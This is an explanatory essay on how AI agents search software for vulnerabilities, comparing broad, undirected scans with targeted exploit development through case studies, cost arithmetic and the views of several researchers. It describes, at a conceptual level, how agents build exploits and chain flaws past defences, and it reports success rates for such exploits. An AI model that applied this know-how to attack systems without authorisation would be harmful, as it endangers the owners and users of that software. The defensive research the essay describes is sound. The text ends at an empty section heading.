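# Undirected search by many AI agents compared with targeted exploit development, and how to judge its efficiency

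## How software flaws are searched for, and what makes a search undirected

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do what its owners do not want. The textbook case is the buffer overflow, in which a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data, does not check how much arrives, and writes the surplus over adjacent memory. Often the program crashes, but sometimes a person who prepares the data carefully can make the program run commands of their choosing. The prepared data is then an exploit, a working means of using the vulnerability.

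People search for software vulnerabilities both to repair them and to break in, and the work is much the same until they find one. For decades it was skilled manual labour with some help from automatic tools, but AI agents now do much of it. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, while a plain chatbot gives a single answer. Some agents get a specific target and task, while others get one or more whole programs and an instruction that amounts to "find something". People disagree about whether such a loose instruction is a sensible way to spend money, partly because they use the same words for different things.

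*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent searches for flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine with no internet connection. The agent reads some of the code, guesses what might be wrong with it, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats these steps until it reports either a flaw, with a demonstration, or that it found none. A run is one attempt by one agent, from its starting instruction to its final report. Searching a large program can take hundreds or thousands of runs. Model providers count and charge for the text an agent reads and writes in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word.

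Agents also report flaws that do not exist, so a search needs a way to tell real findings from false ones. A verifier does this automatically. Good verifiers exist for memory errors such as the buffer overflow, where a detector monitors the program as it runs and raises an alarm at the first improper memory access. Carlini and colleagues sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and every one turned out to be a real bug, which they credit to the detector. Logic flaws are harder to verify. A memory detector would not detect a login page letting in the wrong person, and Carlini and colleagues concede that they lose their near-perfect check for such flaws.

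### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes vulnerability discovery as finding weaknesses in software, and exploit development as using a known weakness to cause unauthorised behaviour. An attacker needs to do both, and the skills overlap, but a searcher can be good at one and poor at the other.

The reason is that modern systems have defenses that can make a real flaw useless on its own. Operating systems, for instance, randomize the locations of code and data in memory, so that someone who can overwrite a piece of memory does not know what they are overwriting. An exploit writer may then need a second flaw that reveals the locations, and perhaps a third to get past the next defense.

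A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, as Anthropic's figures on Firefox show. Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from web pages. When asked to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. The flaws had already been found in both cases, so the difference in results reflects only the models' ability to exploit them.

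Progress in building exploits does not establish progress in finding flaws either. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on them. It could find no public benchmark for discovering flaws in source code on which models still had much room to improve. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organisations jumped after the model's release, but the release came with up to $100 million in credits for searching. More spending on older models might have produced some of the same jump.

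### How human experts choose a target

In targeted exploit development, an expert, human or AI, tries to build a working exploit against a target chosen beforehand. Choosing the target also takes skill, and professionals have habitual ways of doing it.

*Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) interviewed penetration testers, specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems. The testers distinguished between searching for known vulnerabilities and hunting for new ones, and they knew which an assignment called for. On an internal network, they would check whether the server that manages everyone's logins had been set up badly, which is quicker, and would not consider spending days looking for a new flaw in it. Several also said that they look for kinds of flaws they have met before, including a former C programmer who goes after "the errors that I made back then".

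Bug-bounty hunters have more freedom. A company lists the systems that outsiders may test and pays for valid reports, and hunters choose among thousands of such programs. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, had 159 hunters rate what matters in that choice. Scope, meaning which systems and kinds of bug the company accepts, scored highest at 0.156, followed by expected reward (0.120), the table of prices per type of bug (0.117) and familiarity with the technology (0.113). The chance that a hunter ranks one factor above another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Scope therefore ranks above familiarity only 58% of the time, but above the company's home country (0.006) 96% of the time.

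In the same study's interviews, fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope because they expected more exposed software to contain more bugs, and fifteen said or implied that they find bugs more easily in technology they know. Three looked mainly at the prices for minor and moderate bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find a critical one. One sought out companies that pay nothing, where vulnerabilities are easy to find. These are all estimates of where the next bug is likely to be found with little effort. Akgul and colleagues were in effect asking hunters for their priors, which are their beliefs, before looking, about where flaws are likely to be.

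At the high end of exploit development, prestige and money draw researchers to the same targets. Thomas Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, recalls elite exploit developers who learned the inner workings of font libraries in great detail because font code handles a lot of outside data and knowing it gave them a way into browsers, which are valuable and high-status targets. Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for fifteen years, adds that plenty of unglamorous software has never been seriously examined.

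### Fuzzing, the first large-scale undirected method

Fuzzing means feeding a program large amounts of generated input and watching for failures. It began when one of three computer scientists, Miller, Fredriksen and So, was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line, and these crashed standard Unix programs that should have handled them. The three then wrote a generator of random characters, called "fuzz", and fed its output to 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix. They described the experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), and *Communications of the ACM* published the work in December 1990.

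On the six versions that received the full set of tests, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. The lowest rate, 12 of 49, was for a commercial release that its vendor had tested before selling it. One of the bugs came from a programming habit that the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited as one of its ways into computers, so some of the crashes may have indicated security holes.

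Miller and colleagues described their method as a "random walk through the state space" of a program. The generator did not target any particular part of the program or kind of mistake. The experimenters did choose some settings, such as whether to include unprintable characters and how long the input should be, up to 100,000 characters. They counted only crashes and endless loops as faults, so a utility that accepted random input and printed a wrong answer passed. This rule let a script do all the checking, but it also meant that the experiment could not detect flaws with less obvious effects.

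In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Unlike the 1989 generator, modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program and vary those further. Two Google employees, Kilian and Ingram (2026), argue in *From Finding to Fixing* that AI agents have not made fuzzers obsolete. They put OSS-Fuzz's rate of false alarms near zero, and say that continuously scanning large codebases with frontier models costs more than most open-source projects can afford.

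Even so, a person influences which code a fuzzer tests. Someone has to write a fuzzing target, a small piece of code that connects the generator to a particular entry point in the program, and code that can't be reached from any of these entry points stays untested. SC Media reported on 26 bugs that Google said it could not have discovered without new fuzzing targets, which a language model had written. The fuzzing was as unselective as before, but the new targets gave it different entry points.

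### Where direction enters

A search can be undirected in one respect and tightly constrained in another, as in fuzzing. Its direction can come from the choice of program, place in the code, type of flaw, method, or goal.

Choosing the program is the most visible kind of direction, and almost every search has it, if only because somebody must supply the software. The next is direction by place, which means choosing where in the program to look. When Anthropic began searching Firefox with Opus 4.6, people chose to start with the JavaScript engine because it can be analysed separately from the rest of the browser and constantly handles untrusted code. Bug-bounty hunters direct their searches by type of flaw when they read a published report and try the same technique on other companies' systems. Such a search can be broad, meaning that it spreads effort over many places or programs, but it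 is still directed because the hunter knows exactly what to look for.

Prescribing a method can also direct a search, though more subtly, because the method often determines what kind of flaw is found. Fuzzing favours flaws that crash programs, while reading the record of past changes favours flaws that resemble ones already repaired. Agents sometimes direct their own searches in this way. In an example from Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude turned to the change history of the document-processing program GhostScript after fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing. Having found a flaw, it looked for similar ones elsewhere in the code.

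Finally, the goal determines what counts as success, which may be any crash, a flaw serious enough to report, or complete control of a machine.

### A definition, and some neighbouring ideas

In an undirected search, nobody tells the searcher which part of the software to examine (place) or which flaw to expect (type). The other three of the five kinds of direction are allowed, so somebody may choose the program and state a goal and a method, as long as the goal and method don't indicate a place or type.

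If *l* is a place in the code and *k* is a type of flaw, a searcher left alone with a program will divide its effort among the possible pairs in some proportions q(*l*, *k*). Directing the search means changing those proportions from outside, for instance by setting them to zero everywhere except in one folder, or by raising them for buffer overflows. The search is undirected if nobody outside changes the searcher's own proportions, whether or not they are even or sensible.

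Instructions, verifiers and goals nearly always shift q somewhat, so real searches are undirected only to a degree. The 1989 experiment didn't specify where to look or which mistake to look for, but its test for success counted only flaws that crash or hang a program, so the search was undirected only among those flaws.

Such searches may also be described as random, exhaustive, parallel or coordinated, but none of these words means undirected. A random search chooses where to look by chance, which is one possible q among many; a searcher with strong opinions and no instructions is undirected without being random. An exhaustive search covers everything, but it can still be directed, as when someone checks every file of a program for a single named mistake. A parallel search runs many attempts at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't affect who decides where they look. In a coordinated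 search, the searchers exchange information to avoid repeating each other or to build on each other's findings. Someone reading unfamiliar code alone, with nothing particular in mind, is doing an undirected search that is not random, exhaustive or coordinated.

### Three searches put to the test

Three published designs show how the definition works, and where it strains.

In the scans by Carlini and colleagues, a model first rates each file in a program by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Agents then each concentrate on a different file, starting with the most promising. The AI security company AISLE built a scanner that goes through every source file without ranking them. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as a fixed sequence of calls to a small, cheap model, with instructions tuned to memory-safety flaws in C and C++. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging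 multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents received the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and they used a shared forum and decided among themselves where to look.

| | Carlini and colleagues: ranked files | Fort: every file | Anthropic: 45 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People choose it | People choose it | People choose 15 projects |
| Place | A model ranks the files; each agent gets one | All source files, in no order of promise | Agents decide |
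| Type of flaw | None named, though the verifier favours memory errors | Memory errors in C and C++ | None named |
| Method | Agents read and experiment freely | Fixed stages, the same for every file | Agents work freely and review each other's findings |
| Goal | A flaw with a demonstration | A likely flaw for later review | A flaw that is new and valid |
| Undirected? | The system as a whole, largely; the single agent, no | No: directed by type | Yes, within the 15 projects |

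The scanner's search of the FreeBSD operating system's kernel was both exhaustive and directed, because the instructions said what kind of mistake to look for. Fort calls the search "unguided", which is accurate only about where it looked, since nobody picked out promising parts of the roughly 35,000 files. The scanner is also not an agent in the usual sense, because the model never decides what to look at next.

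Whether a ranked scan is undirected depends on what counts as the searcher. Each agent is directed by place, because it is given a file to concentrate on. But a model chose that file. People supplied only the program and a general idea of what makes a file risky, such as handling data from the internet or checking passwords. If the searcher is the ranking model and the agents together, the search is undirected apart from that general idea. Anyone who calls such a scan directed or undirected should say which searcher they mean. The file is also more a starting point than a limit. Ptacek, who got an earlier version of the procedure from Carlini, thinks the file's main use is to vary the path each run takes through the code.

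The 45 agents fit the definition best. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that people had assigned to the core directories of each project. Roughly half of what the 45 agents found lay outside those directories, so assigning locations can make a search miss flaws.

### What a model brings along unasked

Unlike the generator of 1989, which had no information about programs, a trained model has a great deal, so its effort will be very uneven even before anyone gives it a hint. Ptacek points to two sources of this unevenness. From the source code in its training data, a model has learned how parts of well-known systems connect. It has also learned the documented "bug classes", the recurring types of mistake on which exploit developers build. A person who asks an agent merely to find a flaw somewhere therefore still gets a search with a strong prior, though nobody chose that prior for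 the task and it can't easily be inspected.

Copies of one model share that prior. Anthropic describes its agents as "low variance", meaning they often make the same choice where different people would choose differently. In an early version of one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that were starting to build a game chose the same name for their line of work in the shared code. In another, agents were free to create anything impressive, and more than half settled on one of two ideas. Neither experiment involved security, so this is indirect evidence about vulnerability search. It does fit the reason Carlini and colleagues give for directing each agent to a different file in their scans, which is to make the agents less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times.

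An undirected search is therefore still informed, because the model has its own guess about where flaws lie. A person who confines an agent to one directory replaces that guess with their own, which may be worse. A model will tend to look in the kinds of places that past writing about vulnerabilities describes, so its knowledge also has gaps. One researcher whom Ptacek consulted objected that many techniques of the trade are undocumented, and doubted that agents would arrive at them.

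### Two goals that are easy to mistake for one

Undirected search and targeted exploit development usually have different goals, which makes them hard to compare. A broad searcher typically wants to find any flaw in any of many programs. An exploit developer needs a working exploit against one particular program, so finding a flaw in it is not enough.

If a run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a first success is *c*/*p*. In an invented example, an agent can search ten programs at $20 a run. In nine of them, a run has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a flaw. In the tenth, which experts have searched for years, the chance is 1 in 1,000. An agent that spreads its runs evenly over all ten succeeds about 9% of the time, so its first flaw costs about $222 on average and will almost certainly be in one of the nine easy programs. Finding a flaw in the tenth costs $20,000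 on average. If only one in ten of the flaws there can support an exploit, finding a usable one costs $200,000 on average, before any work on the exploit itself. That is about 900 times the $222 for the undirected search, with the same agent, skill and price per run.

Mythos Preview's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, shows the same pattern. Over several thousand scans, it found a number of memory flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. The kernel's layered defences prevented it from turning any of these into a working remote attack. It did build exploits that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, and nearly a dozen of these combined two to four vulnerabilities. The same spending was therefore a success when measured by flaws found, but it produced no remote exploits.

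Letting a model choose its targets can also raise its success rate at building exploits. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws and let it pick those that looked exploitable. It picked 40 and built exploits for more than half of them. That high success rate applies only to flaws the model chose, and someone who needed an exploit for a particular flaw on the list would have had worse odds.

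The value of a flaw is not always clear from the flaw itself. In FreeBSD, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability that a reader of the source code might have dismissed, since a standard protection should have made it harmless. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not apply there. The same undirected run produced both the flaw and the exploit, so broad search can produce working exploits, as targeted development does. However, the team had chosen only FreeBSD, not a component within it, and a buyer who wanted an exploit in a particular component would have needed a different search.

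The right goal depends on who is funding the search. For a group that wants to make open-source software safer in general, a flaw in one widely used library is about as useful to find as a flaw in another, and $222 may fairly represent its costs. A bank that wants to know whether an intruder can get through its own router learns nothing from a flaw in someone else's printer, however little it cost to find. Comparing the two methods on cost requires giving both the same programs, the same standard of success, and the same freedom to abandon a hard target.

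## The argument for broad search and the argument for targeting

Writers who favour broad search rarely set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from several of them, it has five premises:

1. Software contains many flaws, and a lot of them lie where experts seldom look.
2. Checking a reported flaw is cheap.
3. An attempt at finding one costs little.
4. Experts' priors about where flaws lie are unreliable.
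5. Further attempts keep finding new flaws.

People who favour broad search conclude that spending on wide coverage yields more per dollar than spending on choosing targets well. Those who favour targeting answer that knowing a target well is worth more than extra attempts, at least for someone who wants to find a serious flaw in an important system.

### Who makes the argument

Ptacek argues that flaws go undiscovered because expert attention is scarce. A criminal who breaks into a router or a printer may collect a ransom, but a reliable way into the Chrome browser pays far better, so the best people work on Chrome and neglect other targets. Banks and hospitals have come to depend on that neglect without quite realizing it. Agents end the scarcity, and Ptacek expects successful exploit developers to stop choosing targets: "They'll just aim at everything." In the same essay, Ptacek draws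 on Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), which concluded from decades of AI research that building in human expertise had mattered much less than adding data and computing power. Ptacek expects the same of expertise in security.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), security researcher Sean Heelan gave two conditions under which an organisation can get results by buying tokens instead of hiring more hackers. First, an agent must be able to search the space of possible solutions without human help. This requires an environment to work in, suitable tools, and enough ability to explore new solutions when given more tokens. Second, the agent must have a fast and accurate verifier that needs no human. When both conditions hold, what a group can do is limited by the number of tokens it can afford.

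Heelan tried this on a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Agents built on the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in every scenario and Opus 4.5 in four. The exploits were easy to verify because a script can test whether an exploit gives its user an ability that the program should not allow. Heelan expects this approach to work less well on tasks in which a mistake ends the search. An exploit writer can fail a thousand times on a private machine before succeeding, but an intruder in a live network may alert the defenders with a single wrong step.

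Fort treats discovery as the product of intelligence per token and throughput, the number of tokens processed per dollar or per minute. Mythos Preview has high intelligence per token. Fort hypothesized that enough throughput could make up for lower intelligence per token, because a researcher can afford to run a cheap model on every file but has to choose which files to give an expensive one.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, April 2026) states most plainly the claim that spending more money keeps producing results. It compares security to proof of work, the method by which some cryptocurrencies decide who may add to their records. Computers guess numbers until one passes a test, cleverness does not help, and whoever makes the most guesses usually wins. By analogy, defenders must spend more tokens looking for exploits in their own systems than attackers will spend. Breunig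 relied on *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute saw no sign of diminishing returns up to that budget.

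Cheap attempts, cheap checks and steady returns are reasons to spend money on agents, but they would help a targeted search just as much as a broad one. Heelan's experiment was targeted, since every run worked on one known flaw in one program. The reasons to spread the agents out are the two claims about experts, that they leave most code alone and that they guess badly about the rest. If experts do know where to look, someone with a thousand agents should send them all there.

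But low cost weakens the case for targeting. Someone who can afford to have a model read all 35,000 files in an operating system's kernel saves little by selecting the 500 most promising, and risks missing vulnerabilities in the rest.

### The case for targeting

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how engineers at the company, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, first pointed a general coding agent at a body of code and asked it to find vulnerabilities. The agent reported some, but it did not cover the code in any meaningful way. In a program of a hundred thousand lines, before the agent's working memory filled up, one session could usefully examine perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker might reach. In Cloudflare's account, an agent with only a general instruction "wanders". It worked much more like a human researcher when given a particular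 kind of flaw to look for, a particular function to look in and some background on the system. If a searcher can rule out nine-tenths of the code without ruling out the flaw, each later attempt is about ten times as likely to find it.

The model may lack some of that knowledge. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie point out that language models do best on software resembling what they trained on, such as browsers, popular web frameworks and the Linux kernel. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems resemble it much less. An unaided model is likely to be weakest there, and a person who knows the field could supply what it lacks. Ptacek, by contrast, thinks agents do best in the places experts have neglected. Heelan sides with Ptacek and is "almost certain" that agents already available in January 2026 could produce working exploits for a huge number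 of routers and internet-connected cameras in under a week each. Neither essay reports a test on such devices.

Finding a flaw in a chosen target may also require deeper analysis than a shallow scan can provide. Fort tried the cheap scanner on 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's main system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected a handful, but there were others that none of the six models Fort tried could detect. Fort expects the approach to miss many of the more complex logic flaws too. Scanning ten times as many programs would turn up more flaws of the kind the scanner can detect, but it wouldn't help someone who needs a flaw of another kind.

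Value is also concentrated in a few vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by Chauvin, who also co-wrote Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos, reports that in 2025 about 4,000 published vulnerabilities were rated critical, while the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be in criminal or hostile use grew by about 240. Curl, a data-transfer program with an estimated thirty billion installations, has a similar pattern. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says the project could quickly assess more than 90% of recent reports as below high severity, and between 2021 and the autumn of 2026 it published only two vulnerabilities that it rated high. If a few flaws cause nearly all the harm, finding one of them may be worth more than a long list of other findings.

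Someone must also sort the findings. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and that findings hedged with words like "potentially" far outnumbered solid ones. Cloudflare calls this bias reasonable in a tool for exploring but "ruinous" for the people who must work through the reports.

These arguments are weaker than they look when applied to broad search in general. Chauvin thinks that attackers used so few of the critical vulnerabilities because they lacked time, so the 17-to-1 ratio may be weak evidence of what the unused ones were worth. And in September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic using the company's OSS Scanner, which routinely scans many open-source projects, reported one of the curl project's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, rated high. Broad search can still find a rare and valuable flaw, and the question is how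 many minor ones somebody has to read through first.

Cloudflare's experience is not really evidence against broad search either. A single agent with a vague instruction failed, but the company's engineers ended up giving each agent a narrow task and running a great many of these tasks in parallel, which made the search as a whole broad. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considers the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

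### How many flaws there are, and where

By May 2026 Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical. Chauvin thinks many of these were easy to find because nobody had searched most of those programs for vulnerabilities before. That fits Ptacek's account well.

Experts have attacked and defended Firefox for years, yet Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that one release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in a first pass with Mythos Preview. This suggests that flaws are numerous even where experts do look, which weakens the idea that neglect explains where they are.

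Curl used to be the best counterexample, but its later record shows that finding only one flaw is poor evidence that few remain. Epoch AI singled it out as one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and Mythos Preview found a single minor vulnerability in it. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) mentions that earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in eight to ten months, so perhaps few flaws were left. But six weeks later the project fixed 18 more after a community effort, including one that had been there for 25 years (SecurityWeek, *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*). By November, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year (*curl on OSS-Scanner*).

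Counts can also overstate what a search has found. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, recalls an old program in which every database query was vulnerable. Two kinds of mistake accounted for at least 90% of its vulnerabilities. The team wrote one safe way of querying the database and moved every query to it, which removed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two. A scanner that listed them all would have looked very productive, though it would have found very few distinct mistakes. Gaynor still values individual findings because each one exposes a gap in a project's tools, but on this view the fiftieth example of the same mistake adds almost nothing.

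Nobody knows how many flaws a large program holds, and Gaynor calls this one of the hardest questions in security engineering. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* borrows a way to estimate the number from biologists who count frogs. The biologists catch, mark and release 41 frogs, then later catch 62, of which 6 have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, about 6 in 62 of all the frogs in the pond have marks, so the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. The same method would work for two searches of one program, where a smaller overlap between the flaws found would suggest a larger total.

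The formula assumes that the second search is independent of the first. Copies of one model tend to look in the same places, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

### Checking a report when nothing crashes

Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, have examined 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, they judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be of at least high severity. This partly answers Schneier and Lie, who complained in April that outsiders could not tell how often the model raised false alarms. Checking still takes a lot of work, since the firms reproduced and reassessed each flaw, and Anthropic says human checking, reporting and repair now limit progress.

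Some outsiders doubt the high rate of real findings. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger five months into the project. It counted 202 fixed findings and a larger number that were either withdrawn or duplicates. The duplicates are a weak reason for doubt, since they are real flaws that somebody else reported first.

Logic flaws are a harder problem because a memory detector can't catch them. The program runs exactly as written, but not as its makers intended. In one case from 2026, an unusual way of writing a web address made curl accept a cookie it should have refused. A verifier needs the rule about cookies to recognise this fault.

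Such flaws are common. Of curl's 81 confirmed vulnerabilities, Stenberg attributes only 14 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented. A search that relied only on a memory-error detector would presumably have missed most of the other 67.

Agents often attach a demonstration to their reports. This can prove that the software behaves a certain way, but whether that behaviour is wrong depends on what the software is meant to do. In November 2026 the curl project received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, together with programs that reproduced them. The maintainers agreed that 41 described real problems, but accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four reports, three didn't describe bugs and one had the matter backwards. The yield was low partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what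 counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg also says people often report behaviour as a vulnerability when the documentation describes it.

One possible reply is Heelan's method of naming the forbidden outcome beforehand and having a script check whether it occurs. This can work for logic flaws as well as memory errors when the outcome is forbidden in every program, such as an anonymous visitor running commands on the server. Ptacek reports that Carlini's simple procedure found a serious flaw unrelated to memory in Ghost, a publishing system. But curl's rule about cookies applies only to programs that handle cookies, and somebody has to write such rules down before a machine can check them. Automatic checking currently takes little effort for memory errors and for outcomes forbidden everywhere, but other outcomes still require a person who knows the program.

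Even so, the quality of reports has improved quickly. Willison (2026), in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, quotes Mozilla's complaint that false reports take little effort to generate but a long time to answer, and its remark that this changed for Firefox within a few months. Stenberg agrees that invented reports have practically vanished since spring 2026. Reports are now mostly true, but often trivial.

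### What an attempt costs

Published prices differ enormously. In Heelan's experiment, a run with Opus 4.5 that reached its limit of 30 million tokens cost about $30. An attempt at the UK institute's network attack cost $12,500, more than 400 times as much. Fort spent under $100 in total on two operating-system kernels and all the tests on known flaws. Even if the whole sum had gone to the FreeBSD kernel, that would be less than a third of a cent per file.

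The price of an attempt is of little use without its chance of success. Three of ten attempts completed the attack, so each completed attack cost roughly $42,000. The $100 for Fort's scan does not include the work that followed automatic sorting, which left hundreds of suspected flaws. People had to review the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants. Heelan reports that the run that solved the hardest scenario cost about $50, but other runs were working on it at the same time, which brought the total closer to $150.

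An attempt only has to be cheap relative to the value of what it may find. A government that wants a way into a particular network might consider $42,000 a bargain, while a volunteer project might be unwilling to pay $30 a run. Breunig adds that falling prices help defenders less than they might expect, because attackers pay the same lower prices. The amount a defender must spend therefore depends on what an exploit is worth to an attacker.

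### How good experts' guesses are

Ptacek holds that vulnerabilities tend not to be in the obvious "security" parts of a program, such as password storage. Researchers find them by following outside data through the program. On this view, a search limited to the security code would look in the wrong place. Experts don't fully agree, since Carlini and colleagues gave a file that checks passwords as an example of one worth searching early.

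But "follow the outside data" is also an expert prior, and evidently one that Ptacek trusts. Ptacek's other piece of evidence has a similar weakness. Some veteran researchers have run agents on their old targets and found serious flaws they had missed. The researchers had chosen those targets themselves and missed the flaws when reading the code, so a better reader of the same code would have done as well as the agents.

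The strongest sign that expertise still helps comes from a team at Arizona State University, whose work Yan Shoshitaishvili described at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. WeLiveSecurity (2026) reports that the team used older GPT models on the Linux kernel and found about 300 flaws, compared with 479 for Mythos. The team then organised the models' work in stages, as they believed Anthropic had, and found about 600. After further training on the properties of known vulnerabilities, the models found about 1,000. The report does not include the cost of each round, so some of the increase may come from more searching.

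In that experiment the experts used their knowledge to shape how the models worked and what they could recognise, not to choose which part of the kernel to search. Experts have a reason to narrow a search only if they know where flaws are, which is different from knowing what flaws look like. The best evidence against relying on experts to choose where to search is still the experiment in which 45 free agents made about half of their finds outside the directories that people had picked.

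Even if experts guess poorly, that isn't enough to support the argument, because the model's guesses might be worse. Cloudflare noticed that agents drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked for them, and had to send neglected areas back for another pass. Anthropic has the most experience of broad search, yet it now offers its customers a tool that maps a program, identifies likely targets and ranks them by priority.

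### Whether further attempts keep finding something

Breunig's comparison applies evidence about longer attempts to a question about repeated searches. The UK institute found that models got further through a single attack when each attempt had a larger budget. That result doesn't show whether the thousandth search of the same code finds a flaw that the first 999 missed, which is what a defender with a large budget needs to know. Breunig does make the conclusion conditional on models not reaching diminishing returns.

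The programmer antirez objected within days that proof of work is the wrong analogy. In the cryptocurrency puzzle, every guess has some chance *p* of succeeding, so the chance that *n* guesses all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With *p* at one in a thousand, 5,000 guesses all fail less than 1% of the time. A model searching code, by contrast, has only so many meaningfully different ways of reading a given program. Once it has tried them, repeating the search adds nothing, and *p* is zero for a flaw beyond its understanding, so the limit is the model's intelligence.

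antirez's example is an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that a reader can recognize only by combining three separate facts about the code. Weak models sometimes report a problem at the right spot, but in antirez's own trial they were matching a familiar pattern and did not see why the combination was dangerous. Somewhat better models reported nothing, since they no longer made the lucky guess and still didn't understand the flaw. This casts doubt on tests in which a small model "detects" a known vulnerability, because it may have flagged the right lines for the wrong reason. That might not matter to someone who only wants a list of places to check.

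Heelan found the opposite with exploits. As the scenarios got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and he reached his budget limit before the models stopped making progress. However, QuickJS is far simpler than a browser's JavaScript engine, and the exploits relied on known gaps in its defences.

In practice, the large later batches of bugs mostly coincided with a change in who or what was searching. Mozilla credits Opus 4.6 with fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in one Firefox release, and Mythos Preview with fixes for 271 two releases later. In Arizona, the models' organisation and training changed between rounds. Many people using different tools found curl's 81 vulnerabilities. These results are compatible with antirez's view, but also with the possibility that people simply spent more each time.

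Sources disagree about how many vulnerabilities are left to find. Mozilla holds that defects in a program like Firefox are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, has found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the programs it reviewed, reasoning that severe flaws are usually easy to spot once somebody reads the right code. Chauvin makes exceptions for a few types, including the use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The serious curl flaw of September 2026 was a use-after-free, and a scanner found it four months after Mythos Preview had reported only one minor vulnerability in curl. This is a single case, but it suggests that broad search can find these types too.

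### What would refute each premise

All five premises are empirical, and each could turn out true of one program or model and false of another.

| Premise | Chief proponent | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws are many, often where experts seldom look | Ptacek | Independent searches of neglected programs keep returning the same few flaws |
| Checking a report is cheap | Heelan, as a condition | Sorting the reports costs more per confirmed flaw than finding them did |
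| An attempt costs little | Fort | All runs together cost more per flaw than expert work that yields flaws of equal severity |
| Experts' priors are unreliable | Ptacek | With equal budgets and the same model, agents sent where experts choose find more of value than agents left alone, across many programs |
| Further attempts find new flaws | Breunig | One model, searching unchanged code again and again, stops finding anything while other searchers still do |

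The conclusion is only partly empirical, because "more per dollar" depends on what a flaw is worth. The curl project, for example, cannot determine by experiment how many of November's minor findings would equal the serious one from September.

Most published accounts also come from people who succeeded, and only failures could refute any of this. Heelan asked the AI companies to use a very large number of tokens on targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many working exploits they produced, even if there were none.

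## When unguided search beats guided search in theory

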